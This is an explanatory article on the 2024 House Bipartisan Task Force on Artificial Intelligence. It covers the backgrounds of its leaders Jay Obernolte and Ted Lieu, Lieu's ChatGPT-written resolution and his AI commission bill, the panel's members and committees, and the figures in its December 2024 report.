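# The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence: its members and its leaders, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu

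## The task force in brief, and its two leaders before 2023

The House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a temporary study panel of the US House of Representatives. It had twelve Republican and twelve Democratic members and worked from February to December 2024. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, announced the panel on February 20 (Office of Speaker Mike Johnson, 2024). Its job was to work out how Congress could keep the United States ahead in AI and what guardrails the technology might need. The panel delivered its report to Johnson and Jeffries on December 17 (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, 2024, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*). In his statement that day, Johnson called Obernolte and Lieu "Co-Chairs",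 as later writers often do, but the membership lists name Obernolte as chair.

### How the House takes up a new subject

Most work on bills in the House happens in its permanent committees, called standing committees. House Rule X gives each of them a list of subjects. When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker refers it to the committee responsible for its subject, called the committee of jurisdiction. In practice, a nonpartisan officer, the Parliamentarian, makes the day-to-day referral decisions. The committee can hold hearings on the bill, propose changes and report it (send it to the full House).

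Rule X describes broad policy areas, so a single subject often falls to several committees. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* uses roads as its example. The Transportation and Infrastructure Committee handles building and maintaining them, Appropriations decides the yearly spending, Ways and Means has jurisdiction over the fuel taxes that help pay for them, and Energy and Commerce handles car safety. When a bill goes to several committees, the Speaker must name one as primary, and the others should act only on the parts within their jurisdiction.

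AI falls under more committees than roads do. Bills on diagnostic software, military systems and police cameras would go to quite different groups of members. Committees also have some incentive to claim a new subject early. The Congressional Research Service notes that once the House has referred a bill to a committee, that referral becomes a precedent for later bills of the same type, even if it was a mistake that nobody corrected.

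A task force is not part of the committee system. GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force* reported at the time that the panel would write no legislation but would produce a report with principles and broad recommendations. The House can also create a stronger body, a select or ad hoc committee that receives specific matters and reports back to the House. With the chamber's approval, the Speaker can appoint members of the relevant committees to it, as happened in the 107th Congress (2001 to 2003) with the plan for a Department of Homeland Security. Johnson and Jeffries instead set up a task force, chose its members from the committees of jurisdiction and told it to consult those committees, which kept all of their powers over bills. The 24 members could still introduce their own bills, as any representative can.

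A House bill, marked H.R., normally becomes law once both chambers pass it and the president signs it, while a simple resolution, marked H.Res., needs only the House's approval and does not make law. The Congressional Research Service's *Bills, Resolutions, Nominations, and Treaties* lists the uses of simple resolutions as setting chamber rules, making committee assignments, disciplining members and expressing sentiment. Lieu's 2023 resolution, written by ChatGPT, was a simple resolution, so it could not become law.

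The later disputes between members of the panel involve preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. The weaker form is a federal floor. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, which overrides state pollution standards that are looser than the federal standard but lets states adopt stricter ones. The stronger form is a federal ceiling, which prevents states from setting stricter standards. For AI, the practical question is whether states could keep rules tougher than those Congress sets.

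### Jay Obernolte: games, a master's degree and local politics

Obernolte was born in 1970. He learned to program at eight, when his father gave him an Apple II computer and a book on the BASIC language, according to a Washington Post profile that the Press Herald carried in May 2023. In 1992 he earned a degree in engineering and applied science from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), concentrating on computer science. He found work programming games for a company that dealt with Nintendo, though his mother asked whether he wouldn't rather do something with a future.

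He then went to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for graduate study in AI, where he worked on natural language processing and computer vision. The methods in both fields have changed a great deal since then. Natural language processing aims to get computers to handle ordinary human language. In the early 1990s, a system usually did one narrow job. Much of the field still relied on grammar rules and dictionaries that researchers wrote by hand, while a growing group counted patterns in collections of text and used the statistics to decide, for example, whether "book" was a noun or a verb in a given sentence.

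Computer vision, the attempt to get useful information from images, was in a similar state. Programs searched a picture for edges and corners and tried to match them to known shapes. Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, could already read handwritten digits but were far from being able to describe an arbitrary photograph. Obernolte told the Post that both fields remained "a subject of intense research", which was accurate, though by 2023 somewhat understated.

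By his own account, Obernolte was working toward a doctorate when *NFL '95*, a football game he had programmed on the side for the Sega Genesis home console, became a hit. "Either I could finish my doctorate or I could start a company," he recalled in a profile carried by the Press Herald. He chose the company, FarSight Studios, and left UCLA with a master's degree in 1997.

FarSight released its first title, a drawing and animation program for the Nintendo console called *Videomation*, in 1991, so "start" cannot be quite right. After *NFL '95*, he more likely decided to make the company his main work. Sources disagree on when he founded it. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, gives 1988, as do some histories of the firm. Other accounts give 1990, and Bloomberg Government, which interviewed him, reported in *AI Leader Obernolte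 to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025) that he launched it at age 20.

Obernolte more likely founded the firm in 1990 than in 1988. He turned 20 on August 18, 1990. In 1988 he turned 18, having just finished high school in Fresno, so he could have founded the firm that year as a Caltech student only during his first autumn there. A 1988 founding would also leave about three years before the first product. The Revolving Door Project gives another doubtful date as well. It says he stepped back from daily management in 2013 to concentrate on the California State Assembly, but he announced his candidacy in February 2014 and took his seat that December. A company registration would settle the founding year.

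FarSight made family and sports games. Football games for Sega supported the company through the 1990s, until the National Football League restricted its licenses in 2002. FarSight then turned to pinball. For *The Pinball Arcade* (2012), its designers took real machines apart to photograph the pieces, and ran the machines' original software inside the game. By 2013 the company had more than 30 employees in Big Bear Lake, and it has since added bowling, cornhole and pickleball games. Obernolte gained decades of experience running a small software business, but the work was not AI research in the present sense. Programmers also call the computer-controlled opponents in sports games AI, but these have mostly followed rules that a person wrote.

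Obernolte got into politics through flying. He rented space at the local airport and ran for its board, where he served from 2005 to 2010, according to the biography in Voteview's *OBERNOLTE, Jay (1970-)*, part of a database of congressional votes. He joined the city council in 2010, became mayor in 2012 and entered the State Assembly in 2014. There he joined the legislature's technology caucus and worked on technology bills, including what Bloomberg Government called "a major data privacy measure". He was elected to Congress in 2020, with Donald Trump's endorsement, and took office in January 2021.

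### Two claims about his degrees

Obernolte earned a doctorate in public administration from California Baptist University in 2020, with a dissertation on budget conflicts between the executive and legislative branches. He had also started a doctorate in artificial intelligence but never finished it. The podcast The Nation's Leaders from Coast to Coast, in its *Profile of Republican Representative Obernolte from California District 23* (2025), credited him with a Ph.D. in AI, a common mistake that probably starts from the fact that he does have a doctorate.

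The other claim is that he is the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI. *Jay Obernolte*, a biography on the website of the technology policy think tank ITIF, describes him as "the only serving member" with one. *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*, a podcast episode page from the think tank CSIS, uses nearly the same wording. Both date from after the task force reported, and neither counts members' degrees, so the claim may well come from his own office. It is still plausible, because he does have the master's degree and no other member obviously has one by that name.

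The claim could stop being true because of Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who later sat on the task force. In May 2023 he was studying for a master's in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. If he finishes while both men are in office, the claim will remain true only because of how his degree is named. It is safest to treat the claim as a description of Congress around 2025, and to check it again when the new members arrive in January 2027.

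### Ted Lieu: computer science, then law

Lieu was born in Taipei in 1969 and grew up in Cleveland, where his family settled when he was three. He graduated from Stanford University in 1991 with a bachelor of science in computer science and a bachelor of arts in political science. He then turned to law, earning a degree at Georgetown in 1994. He edited Georgetown's law journal, clerked for a federal appeals judge and joined the Air Force's legal corps in 1995, where he prosecuted cases and advised commanders for four years. He stayed in the reserve until 2021 and reached the rank of colonel.

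Lieu joined the city council of Torrance, near Los Angeles, in 2002. He won special elections to the State Assembly in 2005 and the State Senate in 2011, each after the incumbent had died, and took his seat in Congress in January 2015. By 2023 he had been a legislator for about two decades and had served in Congress six years longer than Obernolte.

The two had also been on opposite sides of Trump's second impeachment in 2021. Lieu was one of the House managers, who acted as prosecutors in the trial. Obernolte had voted against that impeachment, and before it against counting the electoral votes of Arizona and Pennsylvania. On most other questions he was closer to the center. A Voteview analysis cited in the Press Herald profile placed him to the left of 87% of House Republicans.

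Lieu's technology work before 2023 mostly concerned legal questions. Early in his time in Congress, he introduced a bipartisan bill to stop states from forcing companies to weaken encryption for the police. The bill was a preemption bill, so Lieu had no objection in principle to federal law overriding the states on a technical subject. In 2022 he introduced a bill to regulate law enforcement's use of facial recognition. He was concerned that the systems police use are less accurate for people with darker skin, which can lead to discrimination (Office of Ted Lieu, 2023). The bill did not pass, and Lieu conceded that it would need more time to win support.

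The same page includes Lieu's most quoted line about himself. In a New York Times essay of January 2023, he wrote that he was "one of just three members of Congress with a computer science degree", out of 535 voting members. That count, from the start of the 118th Congress, depends on what qualifies as a computer science degree. Obernolte's Caltech degree, for example, is formally in engineering and applied science, and his master's is in AI. The Post avoided the problem a few months later by writing of "a handful" of such lawmakers. When the task force began, Lieu described himself more modestly as "a recovering Computer Science major".

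### What their training covered

Gregory Allen, then at CSIS, gave the Post a reasonable explanation of why Obernolte's degree from the 1990s mattered so much in Congress. Members often have to legislate on things they do not understand, so they look for a colleague whose judgment they trust. Allen's example was Bill Nelson, a former astronaut whom other senators consulted about space. Allen thought Obernolte was trying to become that person for AI, but would not say whether he had succeeded.

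Neither leader had studied anything much like ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. The transformer, the network design used in today's language models, dates from 2017, two decades after Obernolte received his master's from UCLA in 1997 and 26 years after Lieu left Stanford. Obernolte's training was closer to the subject, since he had worked on getting machines to process text and images, and he would have known first-hand how badly they used to do it. But he could not have learned from it what a model trained on a large part of the internet would be able to do. In 2023 he compared such models to parrots, which repeat sentences without understanding them. Others in the field made the same comparison, and many disputed it.

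Lieu had a general grounding in how software works, but nothing in his record suggests that he specialized in AI. His deeper training was in law, and his bills reflect it by starting from what police or state governments may do to people and putting the engineering second. Obernolte had no legal training, but he had built and sold software for a living and had written a dissertation on how legislatures and executives fight over money. Between them they knew a good deal about programming and government, but neither had worked on a large modern model or at a company that built one. When the panel reported in December 2024, Lieu said "we don't know what we don't know," pointing to the pace of change in both software and hardware.

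## 2023: a resolution written by ChatGPT and a bill for a national AI commission

Lieu opened his 2023 campaign for AI legislation on January 23 with a New York Times article, *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (Lieu, 2023). It called for a federal agency to regulate AI, and for a commission to work out first what that agency should look like. Lieu had ChatGPT write the opening paragraph by asking it for an attention-grabbing start to an article on the case for regulating AI. Within seconds, it described autonomous weapons in the streets, biased automated decisions and devastating cyberattacks. Lieu then told readers that he hadn't written that paragraph, but he wrote the rest of the article himself.

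Most of the harms that Lieu himself named had already happened. He called some merely disruptive, such as deepfakes (realistic fake photographs and videos) and essays that a teacher cannot tell from a student's work. He said others could kill, and gave the example of a Tesla that stopped suddenly in a San Francisco tunnel in November 2022, apparently because its "full self-driving" feature malfunctioned. The crash injured nine people. He also blamed social media algorithms for helping to radicalize terrorists. He criticized facial recognition both for its errors with darker skin and because Madison Square Garden had used it to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing the company. The software seems to have worked as intended at Madison Square Garden, so better accuracy would not have resolved that complaint.

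Lieu based his argument for an agency on his experience with his 2022 bill on police use of facial recognition. The bill covered one application of AI and took him and his staff more than two years, with help from privacy and technology experts. He argued that Congress could not repeat that work for every use of AI, and that an agency could employ experts, move faster than Congress and reverse its own mistakes. His model was the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines even though nobody fully understands how a molecule will act in millions of different people.

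Lieu had already decided that AI needed an agency to regulate it, but he did not think Congress would go from almost no AI regulation to a whole agency in one step. He proposed that a commission first recommend how to structure the agency, which kinds of AI it should cover and what standards should apply. He wrote that a smart toaster might need no rules, but a self-driving car that can exceed 100 miles an hour does need them. The next month he was more modest about what members knew, saying they would act "once we feel smart enough to know what we're talking about" (Goba, 2023, *The caucus trying to prevent AI-pocalypse*).

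### House Resolution 66

On January 26, three days after the article, Lieu introduced H.Res. 66, a resolution written entirely by ChatGPT. According to his office's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Lieu told the program that it was Congressman Ted Lieu and asked for "a comprehensive congressional resolution generally expressing support for Congress to focus on AI."

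Congressional resolutions follow a set form. A series of clauses beginning "Whereas" gives the reasons, and a resolving clause states what the chamber would be agreeing to. The official text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023), has four whereas clauses:

1. AI could greatly improve people's lives by raising productivity, improving health care and helping with some of the world's most pressing problems.
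2. AI is advancing rapidly and could change how people live, work and interact.
3. Congress has a responsibility to ensure that the development and use of AI are safe, ethical and respectful of Americans' rights and privacy.
4. Congress has a responsibility to ensure that the benefits are widely shared and the risks minimized.

The single resolving clause supports Congress focusing on AI for the purposes in clauses 3 and 4, which it repeats almost word for word. Lieu had asked for something both "comprehensive" and general, but the text is only general. It doesn't define AI or include any of the examples from Lieu's article, and it imposes no duties, proposes no agency and provides no money.

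The House referred the resolution to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which Lieu had just joined. Akin Gump's *Introduction of First-Ever AI-Generated Federal Legislation* (2023), an entry in the law firm's tracker, lists it as the first AI-focused measure of the 118th Congress. The resolution had no cosponsors, and LegiScan's *Expressing support for Congress to focus on artificial intelligence* (2023) shows no action on it after the referral. It lapsed when that Congress ended.

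The exercise showed that ChatGPT, in January 2023, could turn two sentences of instruction into a document fit for formal filing. TIME reported that Lieu did not need to edit the result, and the two published versions support this, differing only in a few commas and the word "Now", which his office had put in brackets. But the test was easy, because resolutions of this kind are short and formulaic, with many published examples for a model to learn from, and this one contains hardly anything specific enough to be wrong. Chatbots of the time were weakest on accuracy. David Broniatowski of George Washington University, interviewed for Spectrum News' *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (2023), warned that the model would tell users false things because it could not distinguish them from true ones. A bill amending an existing statute would have been much harder, because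 one wrong section number changes the law.

The press was mostly amused. Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not* called the 168-word text indistinguishable from the work of staff members, except that ChatGPT had used it to praise itself. Lieu told Spectrum News that he wanted Congress to better understand what AI is and how people can use it, for good or ill, so that the country would not fall behind. He also offered the resolution as an example of how deceptive AI can be. He said AI was then at its horse-drawn wagon stage and would be "a jet airplane with a personality" within a few years. He expected a better ChatGPT within a couple of months, and OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days after the interview appeared.

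Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat who read a ChatGPT-written speech on the House floor that same week, defended himself in similar terms. He called the speech a call to action and denied that he had given it just to be first. A commentator for MSNBC welcomed Lieu's experiment because it took some of the mystique out of AI. The resolution could do little except attract publicity, but that was a reasonable aim when most members had barely looked at the subject. A summary from Ted Lieu's office (2024) overstates the resolution a little by saying that it urged Congress to focus on "the regulation of this emerging technology", since the word "regulation" does not appear in the text.

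### The National AI Commission Act

Lieu introduced the commission bill, H.R. 4223, on June 20, 2023, with Ken Buck, a Colorado Republican, and Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat. His office said in *Reps Lieu, Buck, Eshoo and Sen Schatz Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill* (2023) that Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, would sponsor a Senate version. In the same announcement, Lieu said members should be "humble" about how much they did not know.

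The U.S. House of Representatives' *National AI Commission Act* (2023) proposed a commission of 20 members. The top Republican and the top Democrat in each chamber would have chosen three members apiece, for a total of 12. The President would have appointed four members freely and another four from lists supplied by the opposing party's leaders in the House and Senate, picking two of the five names on each list. This would have given each party ten seats, whichever party held the White House. The commissioners would have elected one co-chair from each side.

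Every commissioner needed a background in at least one of four areas:

- computer science or the technical side of AI
- civil society, including civil liberties, ethics and the creative community
- industry and the workforce
- government, including national security

No area could supply a majority, so each was limited to ten members, but the bill set no minimum for any area. Ten people from industry and ten from government would have met the rule, without a single computer scientist. This gives some weight to a concern that Sarah T. Roberts, a UCLA professor who studies AI, raised in *Congressman Ted Lieu* (Selvin, 2023). Roberts supported the bill but feared that the panel would be "too beholden to industry", and wanted public conversations instead of closed-door meetings. Lieu had promised that the public would see the reasoning and information behind the recommendations, but the bill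 did not require open meetings or published evidence.

The commission would first review how federal agencies already divided up the oversight of AI and whether they were equipped for it. It would then recommend any new government structures and consider whether a body to oversee powerful general-purpose systems was feasible. The bill therefore left open whether to create the agency that Lieu had called for in January. That probably made it easier to support for Buck, who told FedScoop (*Reps. Buck and Lieu*) that he opposed a single AI agency because outside interests could capture it too easily. The bill left less room on whether to regulate, because the final report had to recommend a "comprehensive, binding regulatory framework", with AI applications sorted by risk from minimal to unacceptable.

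The commission bill left open how AI should be regulated, which attracted supporters who wanted different things. Jason Oxman, who led the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, liked the idea of understanding AI before considering how to regulate it. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, compared those risks to nuclear weapons and pandemics and wanted a central authority over advanced systems.

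Ten members cosponsored the bill, five from each party, but Obernolte was not among them. The House sent it to the Science Committee, where he chaired the subcommittee on investigations and oversight. LegiScan's *National AI Commission Act* (2023) records no further action. Like the resolution, the bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended.

### The commission's timetable and the task force's ten months

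The bill counted most of its deadlines from the appointment of the commissioners, so late appointments would have delayed every report. The table shows the dates if everyone had used all the time allowed. The first column of dates is calculated as if the bill had become law on the day Lieu introduced it, though bills of this kind do not become law that quickly. The second is calculated as if it had become law on February 20, 2024, the day the House leaders announced the task force.

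| Step | Deadline in the bill | If law on June 20, 2023 | If law on February 20, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members appointed | 45 days after enactment | August 4, 2023 | April 5, 2024 |
| First meeting | 60 days after enactment | August 19, 2023 | April 20, 2024 |
| Interim report, with any urgent proposals | 6 months after appointments | February 4, 2024 | October 5, 2024 |
| Final report | 6 months after interim report | August 4, 2024 | April 5, 2025 |
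| Follow-up report | 1 year after final report | August 4, 2025 | April 5, 2026 |
| Commission closes | 30 days after follow-up report | September 3, 2025 | May 5, 2026 |

Under the first set of dates, the commission would have delivered its urgent proposals 16 days before the task force existed, and its final report about four months before the task force's report of December 17, 2024. But the commission would have needed thirteen and a half months, against just under ten for the task force. If both had started on the same day, the task force would have finished more than three months earlier, within the 118th Congress, and the commission's final report would have gone to the next Congress. The commission would, however, have corrected its findings after a year, which is useful in a field that changes this fast. Lieu's bill also stated that it should not hold up other AI legislation in the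 meantime.

A commission set up by law would also have had a stronger legal basis than the task force. It could have hired staff, and federal agencies would have had to give it information on request, but it could not have compelled testimony and the bill set aside no money for it. The bill needed the approval of both chambers and the president, and it never got out of committee. Creating the task force required only an agreement between Johnson and Jeffries.

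They also chose sitting members instead of outside experts. The 24 members could ask experts to brief them but could not match the technical knowledge of a well-chosen commission. However, they could take their ideas directly to their own committees, while the commission's experts would have needed to find members willing to take up their framework. As the Office of Speaker Mike Johnson described it, the task force also had a looser job than the commission. It was to consider guardrails that "may be appropriate", with no instruction to produce binding rules. A Republican who doubted the need for new regulation could join without first conceding that it was needed, which would have been harder with Lieu's commission.

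### Lieu's other AI bills

Lieu told TIME that year that Congress could still legislate on "certain discrete problems" while it studied the rest, and two narrower bills fit that approach. In April 2023 he joined Buck, Don Beyer and Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a bill to bar federal funds for any automated launch of a nuclear weapon without "meaningful human control", as MeriTalk (2023) reported. It did not pass. *Reps Lieu, Nunn, Beyer and Molinaro Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2024), from Lieu's office, explains that the second bill, introduced in January 2024, would have required federal agencies and their AI vendors to follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. In his 2023 article Lieu had complained that NIST's guidance had no way to enforce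 compliance. The bill would have given it some force, though companies that did not sell to the government could still have ignored it.

### Obernolte: privacy law first

Obernolte (2023) argued in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, an article for The Hill on May 16, 2023, that Congress should first pass a single national law on personal data. The law would require companies to be open about what they collect and what they may do with it, and would give consumers back some control. He thought it would also keep a few large firms from monopolizing data, which small developers need too.

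The link to AI is less obvious than in Lieu's examples. Obernolte told Fox News that spring that AI has an "uncanny ability to pierce through digital data privacy", and that a government can use it to predict, for instance, which citizens will be loyal. Limits on data collection would give such systems less data to use. He had China in mind, but in The Hill he also asked for guardrails around the American government.

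Obernolte thought the public worried about the wrong dangers, and he repeatedly told colleagues and reporters that AI's biggest risk was not an army of evil robots with red laser eyes. In *The Role of Congress in Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, he said the real risks were deepfakes, unlimited government surveillance and foreign manipulation of public opinion. He also expected AI to displace entry-level and mid-level office workers. He reassured readers that AI was "fundamentally still just software" and could only do what people told it to do. The first claim is true, but the second was already doubtful in 2023, because developers do not write a language model's answers line by line, and ChatGPT made things up without being told to.

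Lieu took the larger dangers more seriously. That spring he signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Bipartisan bill proposes blue-ribbon panel to address AI risks, regulations* (2023), a news report reposted by his office, he was apparently the only elected official to have signed it by June 20. When technologists including Elon Musk called for a pause in AI development, Obernolte answered that even they had no clear idea of what they feared, and that unscrupulous developers would carry on anyway. He was right that the fears were vague, but laser-eyed robots were easy to dismiss, and the signatories of the extinction statement included people who were building the systems.

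His point about unscrupulous actors also counts against his own remedy, because an American privacy law would restrain American companies and agencies but do little about a foreign government making deepfakes. Obernolte wrote that Congress could and must pass the law "this year", but in April 2026 he was still welcoming another proposal for one. In a statement from his office, *Rep. Obernolte Issues Statement Following Release of the SECURE Data Act* (2026), he also complained about a "confusing patchwork of state laws", an argument he would also make about AI.

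### Where the two agreed

Obernolte and Lieu disagreed most clearly over the agency. Obernolte thought a new bureaucracy would only postpone the hard questions and take them away from elected members. In the Washington Post profile carried by the Press Herald, he said Congress should make the rules and keep updating them, while federal agencies "fill in the details." Through his office, he declined to say whether he would support Lieu's commission. Lieu played down the difference, saying, "I'm not sure there's a disagreement on the result."

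Lieu and Obernolte agreed that Congress would have to regulate some AI and that it should learn more first. Lieu's "smart enough" remark is similar to Obernolte's warning in March against acting "without understanding what we're doing," quoted in *Lawmakers research AI to help better legislate tech* (Jones and Pereira, 2023). Both men also worried about deepfakes and about surveillance by companies as well as governments.

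Neither Obernolte nor Lieu wanted to copy the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft. Obernolte thought it handed lawmakers' decisions to regulators. Lieu told FedScoop that its provisions against AI analyzing human emotions were "just really stupid", and he was wary of rules that would hurt innovation if other countries did not adopt them. In May 2023, nine months before Johnson and Jeffries put them in charge of the task force, each told the Post that AI regulation was a bipartisan issue and that they were already working on it together. By the time they were appointed, Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024) reported, a year of forums and proposals had failed to get AI legislation through Congress.

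## The panel of 2024: twenty-four members and their committees

Johnson and Jeffries each appointed twelve members to the task force, although Republicans held a narrow majority in the House and would have had more seats on an ordinary committee. Neither party could outvote the other, so the report needed support from both.

The leaders wanted the report to include principles, recommendations and bipartisan policy proposals. In the announcement from Speaker Mike Johnson's office, Johnson stressed national security and the country's competitive edge, while Jeffries wanted ordinary Americans to share in the benefits "in an equitable manner". Obernolte made the most specific promise, saying the report would detail "the regulatory standards and congressional actions needed" to protect consumers and encourage investment. Lieu hoped to involve the Senate too, and warned that this would not be a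 quick or one-time task.

The report itself calls both men co-chairs. Obernolte's separate title as chair probably reflects only which party held the majority.

### The members

The table gives each member's standing committees in the 118th Congress.

| Member | Party | State and district | Standing committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (chair) | R | California 23 | Energy and Commerce; Science |
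| Darrell Issa | R | California 48 | Foreign Affairs; Judiciary; Science |
| French Hill | R | Arkansas 2 | Financial Services; Foreign Affairs |
| Michael Cloud | R | Texas 27 | Appropriations; Oversight |
| Neal Dunn | R | Florida 2 | Energy and Commerce |
| Ben Cline | R | Virginia 6 | Appropriations; Budget; Judiciary |
| Kat Cammack | R | Florida 3 | Agriculture; Energy and Commerce |
| Scott Franklin | R | Florida 18 | Appropriations; Science; Veterans' Affairs |
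| Michelle Steel | R | California 45 | Education and the Workforce; Ways and Means |
| Eric Burlison | R | Missouri 7 | Education and the Workforce; Oversight; Transportation |
| Laurel Lee | R | Florida 15 | Homeland Security; House Administration; Judiciary |
| Rich McCormick | R | Georgia 6 | Armed Services; Foreign Affairs; Science |
| Ted Lieu (co-chair) | D | California 36 | Foreign Affairs; Judiciary; Science |
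| Anna Eshoo | D | California 16 | Energy and Commerce |
| Yvette Clarke | D | New York 9 | Energy and Commerce; Homeland Security |
| Bill Foster | D | Illinois 11 | Financial Services |
| Suzanne Bonamici | D | Oregon 1 | Education and the Workforce; Science |
| Ami Bera | D | California 6 | Foreign Affairs |
| Don Beyer | D | Virginia 8 | Ways and Means |
| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | D | New York 14 | Natural Resources; Oversight |
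| Haley Stevens | D | Michigan 11 | Education and the Workforce; Science |
| Sara Jacobs | D | California 51 | Armed Services; Foreign Affairs |
| Valerie Foushee | D | North Carolina 4 | Science; Transportation |
| Brittany Pettersen | D | Colorado 7 | Financial Services |

The committee column is the least certain part of the table, because members change committees during a Congress. Lieu joined the Science Committee in January 2023 and may have given up the seat before the panel finished. *118th Congress* (2023), a set of committee rosters from the law firm Holland & Knight, dates from a year before the panel began. Readers can check any entry against the House Clerk's list of April 2024.

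Seven of the 24 members (29%) came from California, which has 52 of the 435 House seats (12%). Florida had four members, all Republicans, while Texas, which has ten more House seats, had one. The technology industry explains some of California's share, since Eshoo represented part of Silicon Valley, but no member came from Washington State, where Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters.

The members' politics also varied widely. Cloud, Cline and Burlison belonged to the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-line conservatives, and Ocasio-Cortez was one of the best-known figures on the Democratic left.

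### How many committees the panel covered

The report says that its members came from twenty committees. By the assignments above, they covered 17 of the House's twenty standing committees, which are listed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Standing and Permanent Select Committees*. The count below also shows which chapters of the December report fall mainly within each committee's field. This matching is approximate because most chapters could fall under several committees.

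| Standing committee | Panel members | Closest chapters in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Science, Space, and Technology | 8 | Research, development and standards |
| Foreign Affairs | 6 | National security |
| Energy and Commerce | 5 | Data privacy; healthcare; energy usage and data centers |
| Education and the Workforce | 4 | Education and workforce |
| Judiciary | 4 | Intellectual property; civil rights and civil liberties |
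| Appropriations | 3 | None |
| Financial Services | 3 | Financial services |
| Oversight and Accountability | 3 | Government use |
| Armed Services | 2 | National security |
| Homeland Security | 2 | National security |
| Transportation and Infrastructure | 2 | None |
| Ways and Means | 2 | None |
| Agriculture | 1 | Agriculture |
| Budget | 1 | None |
| House Administration | 1 | None |
| Natural Resources | 1 | None |
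| Veterans' Affairs | 1 | None |
| Ethics | 0 | None |
| Rules | 0 | None |
| Small Business | 0 | Small business |

The middle column adds up to 49, about twice the size of the panel, because a member who sat on several committees counts once for each. Issa, for instance, is one of the eight members on Science, the six on Foreign Affairs and the four on Judiciary. Six members sat on one standing committee, eleven on two and seven on three.

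The three standing committees without a task force member were Ethics, Rules and Small Business. The first two gaps matter little, since Ethics investigates House members and Rules mostly sets the terms for floor debate. The figure of twenty probably includes bodies that are not standing committees. Hill and Bera sat on the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, Dunn, Steel and Stevens sat on the select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, and Beyer sat on the Joint Economic Committee, which both chambers share. Adding these three bodies to the 17 standing committees with a task force member gives twenty.

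None of the 24 chaired a full standing committee in 2024 or was the senior Democrat on one, though several led subcommittees, including Issa on intellectual property, Hill on digital assets and Lee on elections. A committee's chair largely decides which bills it takes up, so the panel had a practical reason to follow its instruction to consult the committees of jurisdiction.

### Expertise beyond the leaders

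Nextgov's *House forms new task force to tackle AI* (2024) credited every member with some level of AI expertise, which is generous if expertise means technical training. Apart from the two leaders, Foster and Beyer had the clearest technical backgrounds. Foster has a doctorate in physics from Harvard and worked for about two decades at Fermilab, the particle physics laboratory near Chicago. Beyer was still working on his degree in machine learning, and FedScoop called him one of the House's top voices on AI.

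Three members were physicians: Dunn had been a surgeon, McCormick worked in emergency medicine and Bera practiced internal medicine. They could judge from experience how a hospital might use a diagnostic program and who would be blamed for its errors, though their medical training would not help them much in understanding how the program worked. Hill, a former banker, had been leading a working group on AI in finance with Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, since January 2024. Issa had founded a car alarm company and held patents.

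Other members knew the subject from their work in Congress. Clarke had introduced versions of the Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019. The bill would make companies assess the effects of automated systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job or a loan. Eshoo co-chaired the House's AI caucus, an informal group of interested members. In March 2024, soon after joining the panel, Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

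The panel had a reasonable mix of backgrounds for writing about the uses of AI, including doctors for healthcare and a banker for finance. It had less expertise in the models themselves. Foster and Beyer could follow a technical briefing, but no member had built a large language model, so the panel depended on outsiders for questions such as how to test one for dangerous abilities.

### How the panel worked

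The panel heard from more than 100 people in ten months of hearings and closed roundtables. ANSI, which coordinates American technical standards, describes the participants in *House AI Task Force Report Offers Recommendations for AI Policy* (2024) as technical experts, government officials, academics, legal scholars and business leaders. The average of about ten people a month was a respectable pace for members who also had committee work and, in most cases, an election that November.

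In a closed meeting, a member can ask a basic question without giving a rival a clip to use, and a company can discuss its problems more freely. But outsiders cannot tell whose evidence persuaded the panel, because a list of speakers shows only who had access. Sarah T. Roberts, the UCLA professor, raised this worry about Lieu's proposed commission in 2023, and it applies at least as well to the task force.

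Trump had won the presidential election in November, and his technology transition team met with the task force the week before the report came out, Obernolte said, according to FedScoop's *House AI task force releases final report*. Conversations were continuing. The text must have been close to final by the time of the meeting, so the discussion was probably more about what would happen to the recommendations than about their content.

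### What the report recommended

The task force released its report on December 17, 2024, with 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters. Iyer and Hendrix (2024) quote these figures from the document in *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*, and Insurance Journal's *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility* (2024) gives the same ones. But ANSI and Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* give 85 recommendations, as does the leaders' letter in one copy of the report. Most likely, two versions circulated and the letter in one of them was out of date. Counting the recommendations in the official copy would show which figure is correct.

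Sources also differ on the final report's length. Iyer and Hendrix give 253 pages, while Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025), in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI*, give 273. The counts could differ only because one includes front matter and appendices.

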